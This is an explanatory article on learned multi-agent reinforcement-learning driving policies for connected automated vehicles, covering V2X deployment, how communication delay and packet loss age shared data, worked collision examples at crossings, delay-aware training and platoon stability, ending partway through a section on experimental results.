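# Robustness of learned multi-agent driving policies to communication delay and narrow offline data

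## What is a learned multi-agent driving policy?

A learned multi-agent driving policy is a rule, acquired by machine learning, that several vehicles on the same stretch of road use to choose their actions so that the group drives safely and without needless waiting. The vehicles are connected automated vehicles (CAVs), self-driving vehicles that exchange information with other vehicles or roadside equipment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, a policy maps what a vehicle observes and the information it receives to an action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) surveys such policies for merging from slip roads, changing lanes, crossing junctions without traffic lights, and platooning (driving in a close column at matched speed).

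Engineers call the radio link V2V when it connects two vehicles, and V2X when it connects a vehicle to anything, including roadside units and phone networks. ITS America (2023), a US transport-technology association, describes two pieces of hardware: an on-board unit, which is a radio in the vehicle, and a roadside unit, which is a fixed radio that can also connect to traffic signals and sensors.

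A car's own cameras can't see past a parked lorry, and no sensor measures what another car is about to do, but a message can carry both kinds of information. A cooperating car then depends on measurements that another machine took a moment ago, and on a rule learned from limited experience. If the message is late or the experience was narrow, two cars can each make a choice that looks sensible from where they are and still collide.

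### Several cars at a junction without lights

In *SIGN-MAPPO*, for example, Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a policy for a crossroads without traffic lights. Each of the four roads has one left-turn lane and two lanes for going straight on. Of the 90 simulated vehicles, half are CAVs and half have simulated human drivers, split equally among hesitant, ordinary and aggressive. The policy starts choosing actions for a CAV once that car is first in its lane and within 55 metres of the stop line, a distance it covers in about four seconds at 50 km/h. It chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds (the decision step), so it makes roughly 40 choices for each car that has a clear run to the line.

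Each CAV has exact data on its own current state. For every other vehicle, it has a record of position, speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, time spent waiting, lane, intended movement, and whether the vehicle is a CAV. Other CAVs send their records by V2V. Human-driven cars send nothing, so a roadside unit observes them and broadcasts the data. In this model, a CAV therefore gets all its information about other vehicles by radio. A real automated car would also have cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to check the messages against, so it would rely less on them than the CAVs in this model do.

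The policy chooses between Stop and Go. Suppose car A comes from the south and car B from the west, both going straight, and the policy outputs Go for each. The cars exchange these intentions by V2V. A hand-written rule in each car then ranks the Go requests by a priority score. Waiting time counts most in the score, followed by the traffic on the car's own approach, how that compares with traffic on the conflicting approaches, and how close the car is to the line. The car with the higher score keeps Go. The other switches to Stop if the two would occupy the same patch of road at the same time.

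A and B each compute the ranking from their own records, with no shared arbiter. They get the same ranking if their records are identical, but if the records differ, each can rank itself first.

### The same junction in symbols

The standard description of such a task is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each car decides for itself, and partially observable because no car can observe the full state of the traffic. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Fan and colleagues define their Dec-POMDP with seven components.

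The set of CAVs is $\mathcal{I}$, and the set of possible traffic states is $\mathcal{S}$. $\mathcal{O}_i$ is the set of observations car $i$ can have, and $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of its actions, here {Stop, Go}. $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state once all the cars have acted, $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With the paper's value of 0.99 and a step of 0.1 seconds, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

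For this subject the observation matters most:

$$o_{i,t}=\left(s_{i,t},\ \{\tilde{s}_{j|i,t}\}_{j\neq i}\right).$$

The first term is car $i$'s own state at step $t$. The second is the set of *latest valid records* that car $i$ has received about the other cars $j$. The tilde marks the difference between car $j$'s actual position and its position in the newest message. Fan and colleagues point out that many methods for junctions use a shared or synchronised traffic state. This amounts to assuming that the two positions are the same.

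The reward has a part for each car and a part for the group. A car earns reward for making progress, for clearing the junction and for yielding to a longer conflicting queue. It loses reward for delay, for risky Go requests and for collisions. Every deciding car also receives the same traffic term, which is positive for vehicles that have just cleared the junction and negative for vehicles still queuing. Training looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

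$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\bar{r}^{\,\mathrm{veh}}_{t}+r^{\,\mathrm{traffic}}_{t}\right)\right],$$

where $\bar{r}^{\,\mathrm{veh}}_{t}$ is the average of the individual rewards, $r^{\,\mathrm{traffic}}_{t}$ is the shared one and $T$ is the number of steps in a run. The shared term is what can make it worthwhile for a car to wait while three others go through.

### How the group trains

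Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several policies together by rewarding the outcomes of their joint behaviour. This is difficult because each policy is part of the other policies' environment. While policy A learns to behave around policy B, B's behaviour changes too, so what A learned earlier may no longer hold.

According to Hua and colleagues, most MARL algorithms deal with this by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central computer gathers every car's observations and rewards, along with the full state of the traffic, and uses them to judge how good each situation is. After training, each car acts only on its own observation. This method makes learning more stable, but the part of the system that judges situations may train on complete, current information that no car will have on the road.

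Fan and colleagues use multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which trains two neural networks together. The actor outputs the probabilities of Stop and Go, and the critic estimates the total reward to come. Each update makes the actor more likely to repeat, in similar circumstances, actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely to repeat those that turned out worse. A clip removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update (20% here), so that a few lucky runs can't change the policy drastically. Their critic is unusual in that it uses each car's own received records instead of the full state. The training is centralised in that all the cars pool their experience and share one set of network weights.

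After 300 training episodes, the fixed policy got 97.53% of vehicles through the junction in 45 simulated test runs, and 0.10% of vehicles were in a collision. With 90 vehicles per run, 100 of the 4,050 vehicles never got through and about four crashed. A hand-written rule based on time to collision got every vehicle through with a collision rate of 0.20%, or about eight vehicles, but its average crossing took 97 seconds, compared with 35 for the learned policy. The benefit of learning here was mostly speed, since a difference of four crashed vehicles is too small to support much of a conclusion about safety.

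In the same tests, a plainer MAPPO policy, without the explicit map of conflicting routes or any exchange of intentions, had a collision rate of 6.68%. That is about the same as the 6.56% from sending every CAV straight in with no coordination, so a shared reward and a good training algorithm evidently don't guarantee cooperation. The full system relies on the exchange of intentions. When Fan and colleagues removed only this exchange, collisions rose from 0.10% to 1.22% and completion fell to 90.77%.

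### Learning in a simulator, from records, or from both

The policy above learned online, meaning it gathered its own experience during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a loop in which the current policy acts, the outcomes go into the training data, and the policy improves before acting again. Early in training the policy drives badly and would crash on a real road, so researchers train such policies in simulators. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reviews the common simulators, including SUMO and CARLA. SUMO, which Fan and colleagues used, models traffic on large road networks. CARLA provides three-dimensional scenes with simulated cameras and lidar.

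A policy that learns online in a simulator needs very little existing data, because it can try whatever it hasn't yet tried, but its training depends heavily on how realistic the simulator is. The simulator's developers program how the human drivers behave and choose how late messages arrive. If they don't add a delay, the policy trains with instantaneous communication.

Offline learning does without the loop. The training data are a fixed set of records,

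$$\mathcal{D}=\{(s,\ a,\ s',\ r)\},$$

each giving a state, the action taken in it, the state that followed and the reward. The drivers or controllers that produced the records are the behaviour policy, written $\pi_\beta$. The new policy never touches the road or a simulator until training is over. For driving this has an obvious appeal, because recordings are safe to learn from and the traffic in them can be real. But the method assumes that the records cover the situations that the new policy will get itself into, which need not be the ones $\pi_\beta$ got into.

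To learn how to act on late information, a policy needs records of what each vehicle had received when it acted. A recording that lists every vehicle's position on one common clock doesn't contain that, so a policy trained on it learns as if messages arrived without delay.

A third approach trains the policy on recorded driving and then continues in a simulator. One reason for adding the simulator is that, as Levine and colleagues report, many standard methods can reuse old data but often fail to learn well from it alone. The records give the policy a competent starting point, and the simulator lets it learn what happens when it departs from the recorded behavior. Each stage has its own assumptions, and the policy gets no training on conditions missing from both, but the simulator can fill some gaps in the records. For example, an engineer can add message delays even if the records had none,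 and can stage near-collisions that the recorded drivers avoided.

### What is on the road in 2026

Robotaxis are a poor guide to learned multi-agent driving policies because they can't depend on messages from other cars. Zhang and colleagues' list of the equipment an automated vehicle generally needs includes cameras, radar, lidar, motion sensors and satellite positioning, but no radio link to other cars. They add that most reinforcement-learning work on automated vehicles has taken the point of view of a single vehicle. Hardly any of the cars around a robotaxi currently transmit, so its own sensors have to be enough for it to drive safely, and V2X can only be an extra. Robotaxi crash records are therefore evidence about vehicles driving alone.

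China appears to be furthest along in installing the radios. In the first half of 2026, 344,000 new passenger cars there, or 4.03% of the market, had factory-fitted C-V2X (the cellular family of V2X), according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a newspaper report on whether the technology will become compulsory. China had also installed more than 11,000 roadside units by the start of the year. A draft national standard would require the radios in new commercial buses and lorries 25 months after it takes effect. The engineer Li Keqiang, chief scientist of China's national centre for connected vehicles, expected the country's vehicle-road-cloud programme to reach production cars in 2026 through apps and dashboard screens, with the link to the driving system planned for 2027, so for now the programme's information goes mainly to a human driver.

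The United States started earlier but has made less progress. Its regulator set aside radio spectrum for connected vehicles in 1999, then gave part of it to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed users in 2020, according to the congressional audit office (GAO, 2022). The national plan of 2024 aims for V2X on 20% of highways and at 25% of major intersections by 2029, and nationwide by 2036, according to Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* Progress in 2026 looks more like a trial than a rollout. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes three sites, in Arizona, Texas and Utah, that must each prove their systems work before funding is released for the next phase of a $60 million programme. The demonstrations in Texas and Utah, held in July and August, showed green lights for emergency vehicles, warnings to drivers about to run a red light, and alerts about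 pedestrians and cyclists. These functions are useful, but none of them involves several automated cars agreeing among themselves which goes first.

The state of direct V2X in Europe is less clear. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 5GAA acknowledges a "lack of harmonised progress" in the European Union, where the conditions for using the radio band are still uncertain. 5GAA is an industry association that exists to promote C-V2X, so its assessment is probably not too pessimistic. Its roadmap progresses from warning the driver to assisting the driver to cooperative driving, and deployments in 2026 are mostly at the warning stage.

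Learned cooperative driving is even less mature. In 2023, Hua and colleagues judged its real-world use to be "in its early stages". In 2026, Fan and colleagues still listed hardware tests and measured radio traces as future work. That year, USDOT was inviting proposals for a cooperative-driving prototype in a manufacturer's car, with up to $5 million in total for the winners. Researchers who want to test cooperative driving on hardware sooner and more cheaply can use the US Federal Highway Administration's *CDA 1Tenth*, which provides parts lists and build instructions for a scaled-down automated car.

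## How late do messages between vehicles arrive, and why is that dangerous?

A short message sent directly from one car to another typically takes less than 5 milliseconds to arrive. That delay alone hardly matters, since a car at 50 km/h travels 7 centimetres in 5 ms. But the position in the message is already old when the radio sends it, and it keeps ageing at the receiver until the next message arrives. On a link that takes 10 ms, a car can easily be acting on a position that is 200 ms old. Some of the messages researchers want cars to exchange take seconds to arrive.

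### Where the time goes

Communication delay is the time from measuring a vehicle's state to another vehicle being able to use that measurement. It builds up in six places:

1. Sensing. A camera, lidar or satellite receiver takes a measurement, and software turns it into positions and speeds.
2. Computing the message. The sender selects, compresses and encodes what it will send.
3. Waiting for the next transmission. Vehicles mostly send on a schedule, so a new measurement has to wait its turn.
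4. The radio channel. The message occupies the air for a time that depends on its size, and other transmitters may be using the channel.
5. Lost packets. If a message never arrives, the receiver has to wait for a later one.
6. Processing at the receiver, which decodes the message and matches it to the car's own view of the road.

The car then has to choose an action and carry it out. It keeps moving during this time, which isn't part of the communication delay.

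*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) measures the delay at a crossing on a Tokyo campus, where a roadside computer watched the junction by lidar and controlled a car over Wi-Fi. The computer took 28.8 ms to turn its sensor data into a description of the traffic and 42 ms to decide what the car should do. Transmission took 8.5 ms, and the car needed another 100 ms to begin responding. The total is 179 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres. Transmission accounts for less than 5% of that delay. The case is also favourable, because only one car was physical (the other existed in software) and the total leaves out delays from waiting for a transmission and from lost packets.

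A message sent through a phone network passes through more stages. *Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) models a message sent from car to car through a server, and adds up the delays in the radio link, the operator's transport and core networks, the internet connection and the server. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) measures half of such a trip. Fourteen sensor units around a roundabout sent 839,951 messages to a cloud server over commercial 5G in about 100 minutes. On average, processing at the unit took 52.1 ms and the network took 28.3 ms. Fewer than one message in 10,000 took longer than 200 ms to cross the network. These figures don't include the time a plan or warning would take to travel from the cloud to a car.

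*NS3Learn* (2026) cites an analysis of an older cellular V2X standard that found four causes of packet loss. A radio can't receive while it is transmitting. The signal may be too weak for the receiver to detect, or detectable but too degraded to decode. And two vehicles may transmit at the same time on the same channel, so their messages collide. Collisions become more likely as more cars transmit, so the link tends to get worse in dense traffic.

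### Age of information

Latency describes the trip of one message. A driving policy needs a different quantity, the age of information, which is how old the newest received data are at the moment of use:

$$A(t)=t-u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the time at which the sender took the newest measurement that has arrived. Suppose a car sends a fresh measurement every $p$ seconds and each message takes $\ell$ seconds. The age is $\ell$ when a message arrives, then climbs steadily to $\ell+p$ before the next one replaces it. Its average is $\ell+p/2$.

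Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a test bed of one-tenth-scale cars that exchanged data over Wi-Fi five times a second, with a measured latency of 10 to 20 ms. Because messages were sent $p$ = 200 ms apart, the data were 210 to 220 ms old just before each new message arrived. The policy chose an action ten times a second, so it used each message twice, and the second time the data were at least 110 ms old. Eliminating the latency would reduce these ages by at most 20 ms, while sending ten times a second would reduce the worst one by 100 ms.

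Each lost message adds another full interval, so after $n$ losses in a row the age reaches $\ell+(n+1)p$. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured packet loss with commercial C-V2X radios on three cars and a roadside unit, at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks. Even after the data was cut to fit the link's capacity, 38% of packets were lost, and the latency was 31 ms. If a car sent ten messages a second at that loss rate and the losses were independent, about one message in seven would be followed by two losses, and the age would reach 331 ms. Real losses probably cluster, because a building that blocks one message is likely to block the next, and this should make long gaps more common than the estimate implies.

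The share of packets delivered is a poor guide on its own, because a link could deliver every packet and still leave the receiver with half-second-old data if the sender transmits only twice a second. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) reports it alongside the inter-packet gap, the average time between messages that arrive from a given vehicle.

The danger also depends on what the receiving software does when a message is missing. The obvious choice is to keep the last record and let it age. Fan and Chung, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for CAV Cooperative Merging Considering Communication Failure*, instead replaced the missing values with zeros in their simulation of motorway merging. Their policy takes in the six nearest vehicles, and zeros also fill the empty places when fewer than six are nearby, so the policy cannot distinguish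 a car whose message was lost from no car at all.

### What field tests have measured

Short messages sent over a direct radio link can arrive within a few milliseconds. On a test bed in Dresden, *VALISENS* (2025) measured a one-way delay of 3 ms on average and 5 ms at most. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (Savarese, Cauchi and colleagues, 2026) measured 1 to 4 ms in Modena with the car parked beside the roadside unit, depending on how densely the radio packed data into the signal. When the car drove around the neighbourhood, reception depended heavily on the antenna. One roadside unit received reliably up to about 175 metres, and a similar one with external antennas reached about 300 metres. Packet loss varied from street to street, and reception was weaker in side streets without a clear line of sight.

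Delays are less predictable on ordinary consumer hardware. *Light commodity devices for building vehicular ad hoc networks* (2025) reports average delays between two moving cars, 25 metres apart, of 10 ms to about 116 ms depending on the devices. Smith and colleagues say delays in production V2X networks are 50 to 200 ms because of congestion, handovers and security checks, but they cite no measurement, and the tests on dedicated radios found far shorter delays. But those tests had few transmitters, so delays on a crowded road could be much longer.

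The delays get serious when cars share what their sensors see. Many cooperative perception systems send intermediate data from a neural network, which takes far more space than a list of positions. Wu and colleagues timed six such systems over their C-V2X radios, and none could deliver a frame within 100 ms. The most compact needed 59.5 kilobytes from each partner, which took 298 ms. The largest needed 30 megabytes from three partners, which took 107 seconds.

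Adding partners can make a car's perception worse when messages arrive late. V2VNet, the system with the largest messages, was scored from 0 to 1 on detecting vehicles. On an ideal network, its score rose from 0.42 with one roadside partner to 0.75 when two cars joined. Over the real radio, adding the same two cars lowered its score from 0.33 to 0.23, because the delay in sending their data outweighed the benefit of their extra viewpoints.

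*Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) examines the most compact of the six systems more closely. With three partners, its data take 893 ms to arrive, so at ten frames a second the receiver combines its current view with views that are eight frames old. In one scene, a vehicle had moved 5.6 metres in 0.8 seconds, and the detector missed it and reported a vehicle at the position it had left. Across the paper's test set, the delay cut the strictest accuracy score from 23.8 to 17.0 out of 100. On a separate set of scenes, a delay of one frame caused more than half of the loss that eight frames caused.

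Yang and colleagues also tried adding a small stream of fresh updates to the late data. A stream with 6.1% of the full message's bytes arrived on time, while one with 11.3% arrived a frame late and scored 5.4 points lower. This suggests that, for a moving vehicle, a small update that arrives on time can be more useful than a larger one that arrives 100 ms later. The team calculated these delays from the link's measured speed and applied them to recorded data, so the delays didn't capture moment-to-moment variation.

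Messages written by language models are the slowest to arrive. In some recent systems, a large neural network drives each car and describes its plans to the other cars in ordinary sentences. *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026) measured how long it took to write and send these messages in the CARLA simulator. The driving model LMDrive, which has about 7 billion parameters, took 8.0 to 8.5 seconds. Another 7-billion-parameter model took 7.8 seconds, and one with half a billion took 1.3 seconds. The messages were only about 2 to 2.5 kilobytes, so sending them takes little time. Nearly all the delay comes from generating the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

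A car at 50 km/h travels more than 110 metres in 8 seconds, so a description of what it sees or plans to do at a junction would often arrive after it had driven through. Chen and colleagues used RTX 3090 graphics cards, which are several years old. Newer hardware would help, but it would have to be about 80 times faster to fit such a message into a decision step of 0.1 seconds. Their own method, LACO, transmits part of the network's internal state instead of text. This takes 203 to 430 ms, which is still two to four decision steps.

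| What the car sends | Measured delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Short status message, direct radio (*VALISENS*) | 3 ms | 4 cm |
| Roadside detections to a cloud server over 5G, including processing (*Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments*) | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Compact perception data from one partner (Wu and colleagues) | 298 ms | 4.1 m |
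| The same from three partners (Wu and colleagues) | 893 ms | 12.4 m |
| Internal state of a driving model (Chen and colleagues) | 203–430 ms | 2.8–6.0 m |
| Text from a 7-billion-parameter driving model (Chen and colleagues) | 7.8–8.5 s | 108–118 m |

### What the standards allow

V2X standards usually limit latency to 100 ms, but the data can be much older than that. ETSI, the European standards body, limits awareness messages, the short broadcasts in which a vehicle gives its position and speed, to ten a second. *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication with Multiple LED Transmitters* (2026) gives ETSI's rules for collective perception messages, which list the other road users that a vehicle has detected. A vehicle must generate one every 100 to 1,000 ms, and in safety-critical uses must transmit the data within 100 ms of generating them. A sender could therefore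 obey both rules and still leave its partners with data 200 ms old if it generates a message every 100 ms, or 1.1 seconds old if it generates one every 1,000 ms, not counting transmission time.

The requirements for warnings have the same gap. A table in *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) gives a maximum latency of 100 ms for warnings about both emergency vehicles and slow vehicles. However, an emergency vehicle must send a message every 100 ms, while a slow vehicle must send one only every 500 ms. The last position received from a slow vehicle can therefore be up to 600 ms old and still meet the requirements, compared with 200 ms for an emergency vehicle.

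That may be fine for alerting someone to a tractor. A cooperative manoeuvre needs fresher data, because each car's action must fit what the other is doing at that moment. The Tokyo experiment compares its 42 ms decision time with a requirement of 500 to 1,000 ms from 3GPP, the body that writes the cellular standards. But a car at 50 km/h covers 7 to 14 metres in that time, so meeting this requirement is very little evidence that two cars can safely share a crossing. The delay they can tolerate depends on their speeds and distances.

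### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars approach a crossing on different roads, both at 13.89 m/s (50 km/h). Car A is 20 metres from the point where their paths cross, and car B is 19 metres from it. Both follow the rule that the nearer car goes first, so B should go and A should stop.

Each car knows its own current position, but its information about the other car is 180 ms old, which is ordinary on a link with five messages a second. A car travels 2.5 metres in that time, so each car places the other 2.5 metres too far back. Car A is 20 metres from the crossing point and places car B 21.5 metres from it, so A goes. B is 19 metres away and places A at 22.5 metres, so B goes too. They reach the crossing point 72 ms apart, but a car 4.5 metres long needs 324 ms to clear it, so they collide.

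A makes the mistake whenever B's apparent distance is greater than A's own:

$$19+13.89\,A_B>20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A_B>\frac{1}{13.89}\approx 0.072\ \text{s},$$

where $A_B$ is the age of A's data about B. The error therefore starts above 72 ms. More generally, the data have to be fresher than the difference in distance divided by the speed. A lead of 5 metres would tolerate 360 ms, and a lead of 10 centimetres would tolerate 7 ms. No fixed latency limit makes this rule safe, because two cars can always be closer to a tie.

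Newer messages may not prevent a collision, since each one also arrives late. If A can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, which leaves a little under 0.6 seconds to change its decision. While the data stay 180 ms old, A repeats its mistake at every decision step. It may not do much better if the data's age rises between messages and falls when one arrives, because A may choose Stop just after a message arrives and Go again 100 ms later.

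Delay is especially bad for the nearest-first rule because an old position always makes an approaching car look farther from the crossing than it is, which pushes both cars towards Go. Random position errors would make both cars stop about as often as they made both go, but these errors can be larger. Savarese and colleagues saw satellite positions several metres off in their part of Modena, and on a street like that the rule would be unreliable even without delay.

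The natural remedy is to extrapolate B's position. If the message contains a speed and a timestamp, A can calculate that B has moved 2.5 metres since the measurement, place it at 19 metres, and stop. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) uses a similar correction for messages from a roadside unit. It assumes a constant transmission delay of 10 ms, but acknowledges that real delays vary, so a real car would have to calculate them from time differences.

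Extrapolation removes the error completely only while speeds stay constant. If the other car accelerates or brakes at a rate $a$, the estimate is wrong by $\tfrac12 aA^2$. At 180 ms, even braking at 8 m/s² produces an error of only 13 centimetres, well within B's one-metre lead. At 893 ms, the same braking produces an error of 3.2 metres. This error is on the safe side, because the other car is farther away than estimated. But if B accelerates at 3 m/s² for 893 ms, it ends up 1.2 metres nearer the crossing than A estimates, and A goes when it shouldn't. Extrapolation therefore works well for the delays of short status messages but poorly for the delays of shared perception.

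Extrapolation has two other limitations. It requires the cars' clocks to agree, but Wu and colleagues note synchronisation errors of 30 to 50 ms between vehicles in earlier driving datasets, and a car at this speed travels 40 to 70 centimetres in that time. It also can't detect a change of intention. If B announced Go 180 ms ago and has since switched to Stop, the switch can't be calculated from B's old position and speed.

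### The delayed decision process

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state is enough to choose a good action. Delay breaks this assumption because a car that was 20 metres from the line two steps ago could be in very different situations now, depending on whether it has been braking since.

Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, set out the standard repair, for a single decision-maker whose observations arrive $\Delta$ steps late. The policy receives the old state together with every action it has taken since:

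$$x_t=\left(s_{t-\Delta},\ a_{t-\Delta},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1}\right).$$

This augmented state contains everything the decision-maker knows that bears on the present, so the probabilities of the next augmented state depend only on the current one and the new action. The delayed problem becomes an ordinary decision process, so ordinary algorithms work on it.

The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and a delay of $\Delta$ steps, there are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|^{\Delta}$ augmented states. If the only actions are Stop and Go, a delay of two steps multiplies the number of states by 4, and a delay of nine steps (about 893 ms) multiplies it by 512. Fan and Chung's merging cars have five actions: keep going, speed up, slow down, and change lane to the left or right. With five actions, the same delays multiply the number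 of states by 25 and nearly 2 million. A neural network's training data doesn't have to cover every combination, but the network needs enough data to learn what the combinations have in common. Zhan and colleagues identify this need for data as the main weakness of the approach.

An alternative is to use the history to estimate the present. The belief is the probability of each possible current state, given the augmented state:

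$$b(s_t\mid x_t)=\int\prod_{i=0}^{\Delta-1}\mathcal{P}\left(s_{t-\Delta+i+1}\mid s_{t-\Delta+i},\,a_{t-\Delta+i}\right)\,ds_{t-\Delta+1}\cdots ds_{t-1}.$$

The calculation starts from the old state, applies the first action taken since then, works out how likely each next state is, and repeats this with each later action until it reaches the present. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of states that end in the same present state. If the motion is perfectly predictable, only one sequence is possible and the belief is a single state. The extrapolation at the crossing was a belief of this kind, and it assumed constant speed. A neural network can learn a better model of motion from data, but its errors compound because each prediction starts from the previous one.

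Delay is harder to handle with several cars. Car A has a record of its own recent actions, but not of what car B has done in the last 180 ms. To estimate that, A needs a model of B's policy, and B's actions depend in turn on B's outdated information about A.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, extend the augmented state to a group of $N$ vehicles, each with its own delay $k_i$:

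$$\mathcal{X}=\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}_1^{k_1}\times\cdots\times\mathcal{A}_N^{k_N}.$$

They model delay as actions that take effect late, and convert late observations into the same form. With ten cars, two possible actions per car and a delay of two steps, the action histories alone have $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. No car has all of this information when it drives. In their design, each car's policy receives only its own observation and its own list of pending actions.

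### Why a varying delay is harder

A fixed delay is simple to handle at the crossing, without fresh data or extrapolation. If every message is exactly 180 ms old, A can compare B's reported position with its own position 180 ms ago. That gives 21.5 metres for B and 22.5 for A, so A stops. B compares the same two numbers and goes. The cars agree because they both use the same positions, even though those positions are out of date.

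If the delay and the speeds vary, both cars can still decide to go. Suppose A is 19 metres away at 15 m/s and B is 19.5 metres away at 10 m/s. A's newest data about B are 60 ms old. A was then 19.9 metres away and B 20.1, so A was nearer, and A goes. B's newest data about A are 180 ms old. A was then 21.7 metres away and B 21.3, so B was nearer, and B goes too. Each car correctly compares both distances at the same moment, but they disagree because A uses data from a later moment than B does.

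A varying delay only makes a single car less certain about the present, but in a group it also means that each car can have different information about the same traffic, and no car knows exactly what information the others have. Ten cars have 90 one-way links between them, and each link can have its own delay, which changes as cars move behind buildings or compete for the radio channel. Liu and colleagues' formula uses one delay per vehicle, which describes slow brakes reasonably well but a radio network only roughly.

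Zhan and colleagues treat a varying delay as fixed at its maximum, which they describe as a common simplification in control. A car can do this by holding every message until it reaches the maximum age. The pictures then match again, but all data become as old as the slowest message. This approach also requires a maximum delay, and there isn't a firm one where packets get lost, since a car behind a building may miss any number of messages in a row.

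Variable delay also makes training harder. A policy that has always seen data two steps old can learn to allow for two steps of movement without representing the delay. It then overcorrects when a message is newer than that and undercorrects when one is older. Smith and colleagues therefore trained some of their policies with delays drawn at random from zero to five steps. A policy trained this way has to choose actions that are acceptable across a range of possible current situations, unless it also receives the age of each message and can tell how much to correct.

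### Delay in a platoon

Engineers call a platoon string stable if a disturbance, such as the leader braking lightly, gets no larger as it passes from car to car towards the back. If the platoon is not string stable, a slight slowdown by the leader makes the fifth car brake firmly and may force the fifteenth to make an emergency stop.

A simple model shows how delay limits the spacing. Let each car choose the speed at which it would cover the gap in front of it in $h$ seconds (the time gap), and let it respond $\tau$ seconds late:

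$$v_i(t)=\frac{g_i(t-\tau)}{h},$$

where $g_i$ is the gap ahead of car $i$, not counting any fixed distance that the cars keep at a standstill. If the speed of the car in front rises and falls with frequency $\omega$, the follower's speed does the same, but with its swing multiplied by

$$|G(\omega)|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+h^2\omega^2-2h\omega\sin(\omega\tau)}}.$$

String stability requires this factor to be at most 1 at every frequency, which means $h\omega\ge 2\sin(\omega\tau)$. Since $\sin(\omega\tau)$ is never greater than $\omega\tau$, and almost equals it for slow oscillations, the condition comes down to

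$$h\ge 2\tau.$$

For cars that respond only to the gap ahead, the standard result is that the smallest stable time gap is twice the delay $\tau$. This delay covers everything from measurement to movement, including slow brakes. The Tokyo system's total of 179 ms would require a time gap of at least 0.36 seconds, or 9 metres at 90 km/h. At 0.3 seconds, the worst oscillation would grow by 8% from each car to the next, so the tenth follower's oscillation would be more than twice as large as the leader's.

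Messages can improve on this, because the leader can broadcast that it is braking before the gap changes. If messages arrive instantly, followers can safely drive closer together. This advantage shrinks as the delay grows, and the exact minimum safe distance depends on how the controller weighs the broadcast against the measured gap. With a delay of 893 ms, a car that relied on shared perception to measure the gap would need to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, or 45 metres at 90 km/h, which is about the distance careful human drivers already keep.

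## What have experiments found about delay in learned cooperative driving?

Most experiments have found that late or missing messages make learned driving worse, but they differ on whether the delay causes more collisions or only longer journeys. On a simulated highway, a policy trained without delay had 15 collisions when messages arrived two steps late, while a policy trained with that delay had 2. At a simulated junction, delays of up to 180 ms lengthened journeys but barely changed the collision rate. For cars that receive data from roadside lidar, a delay of 600 ms increased the average error of the planned path by less than 2 centimetres. These results conflict less than they seem to, mostly because the researchers compared different things.

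Yuan, Chung and colleagues (2023) described *DACOM* as the first study of how communication delay affects cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They gave each vehicle an extra network that chooses how long to wait for messages before acting, since waiting brings in more information but delays the response. At a crossing with four vehicles, this method had fewer collisions than four of the five alternatives. The fifth had even fewer, but its vehicles reached their destinations much less often.

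The average delay at that crossing was only 10% of a decision step. Yuan and colleagues tried longer delays, up to 90% of a step, in a game where predators chase prey. Above 70%, their agents scored about the same as agents that never communicated. Methods that ignored the delay could do even worse.

### Training with delay

The strongest evidence that training with delay helps comes from Smith and colleagues. On their simulated highway in CARLA, each car uses its own sensors and delayed data from its neighbours to choose whether to keep its lane, change lane, speed up, brake or make an emergency stop.

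At a fixed delay of two steps, the policy trained with that delay had 2 collisions over 50 test episodes. It had a safety shield, which is a separate check that blocks or changes dangerous actions. An earlier policy from the same research group had a shield but no allowance for delay, and it had 15 collisions. A policy trained with random noise in its observations had 10. When the team kept the delay in training but removed the shield, there were 42. (The paper describes its results as averages over the 50 episodes, but 42 collisions per episode is implausible, so these are probably totals.)

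Training with delay may not explain the whole drop from 15 to 2. The new shield also keeps larger safety margins to allow for old data, so the two policies may differ in their shields as well as their training. The shield seems to matter more than the training, since the unshielded policy did much worse than the shielded one that had never trained with delay.

The results include no test with instantaneous messages, so they don't measure the effect of delay itself. Delay might have caused all 15 of the older policy's collisions, or only 3 if the other 12 would have happened anyway.

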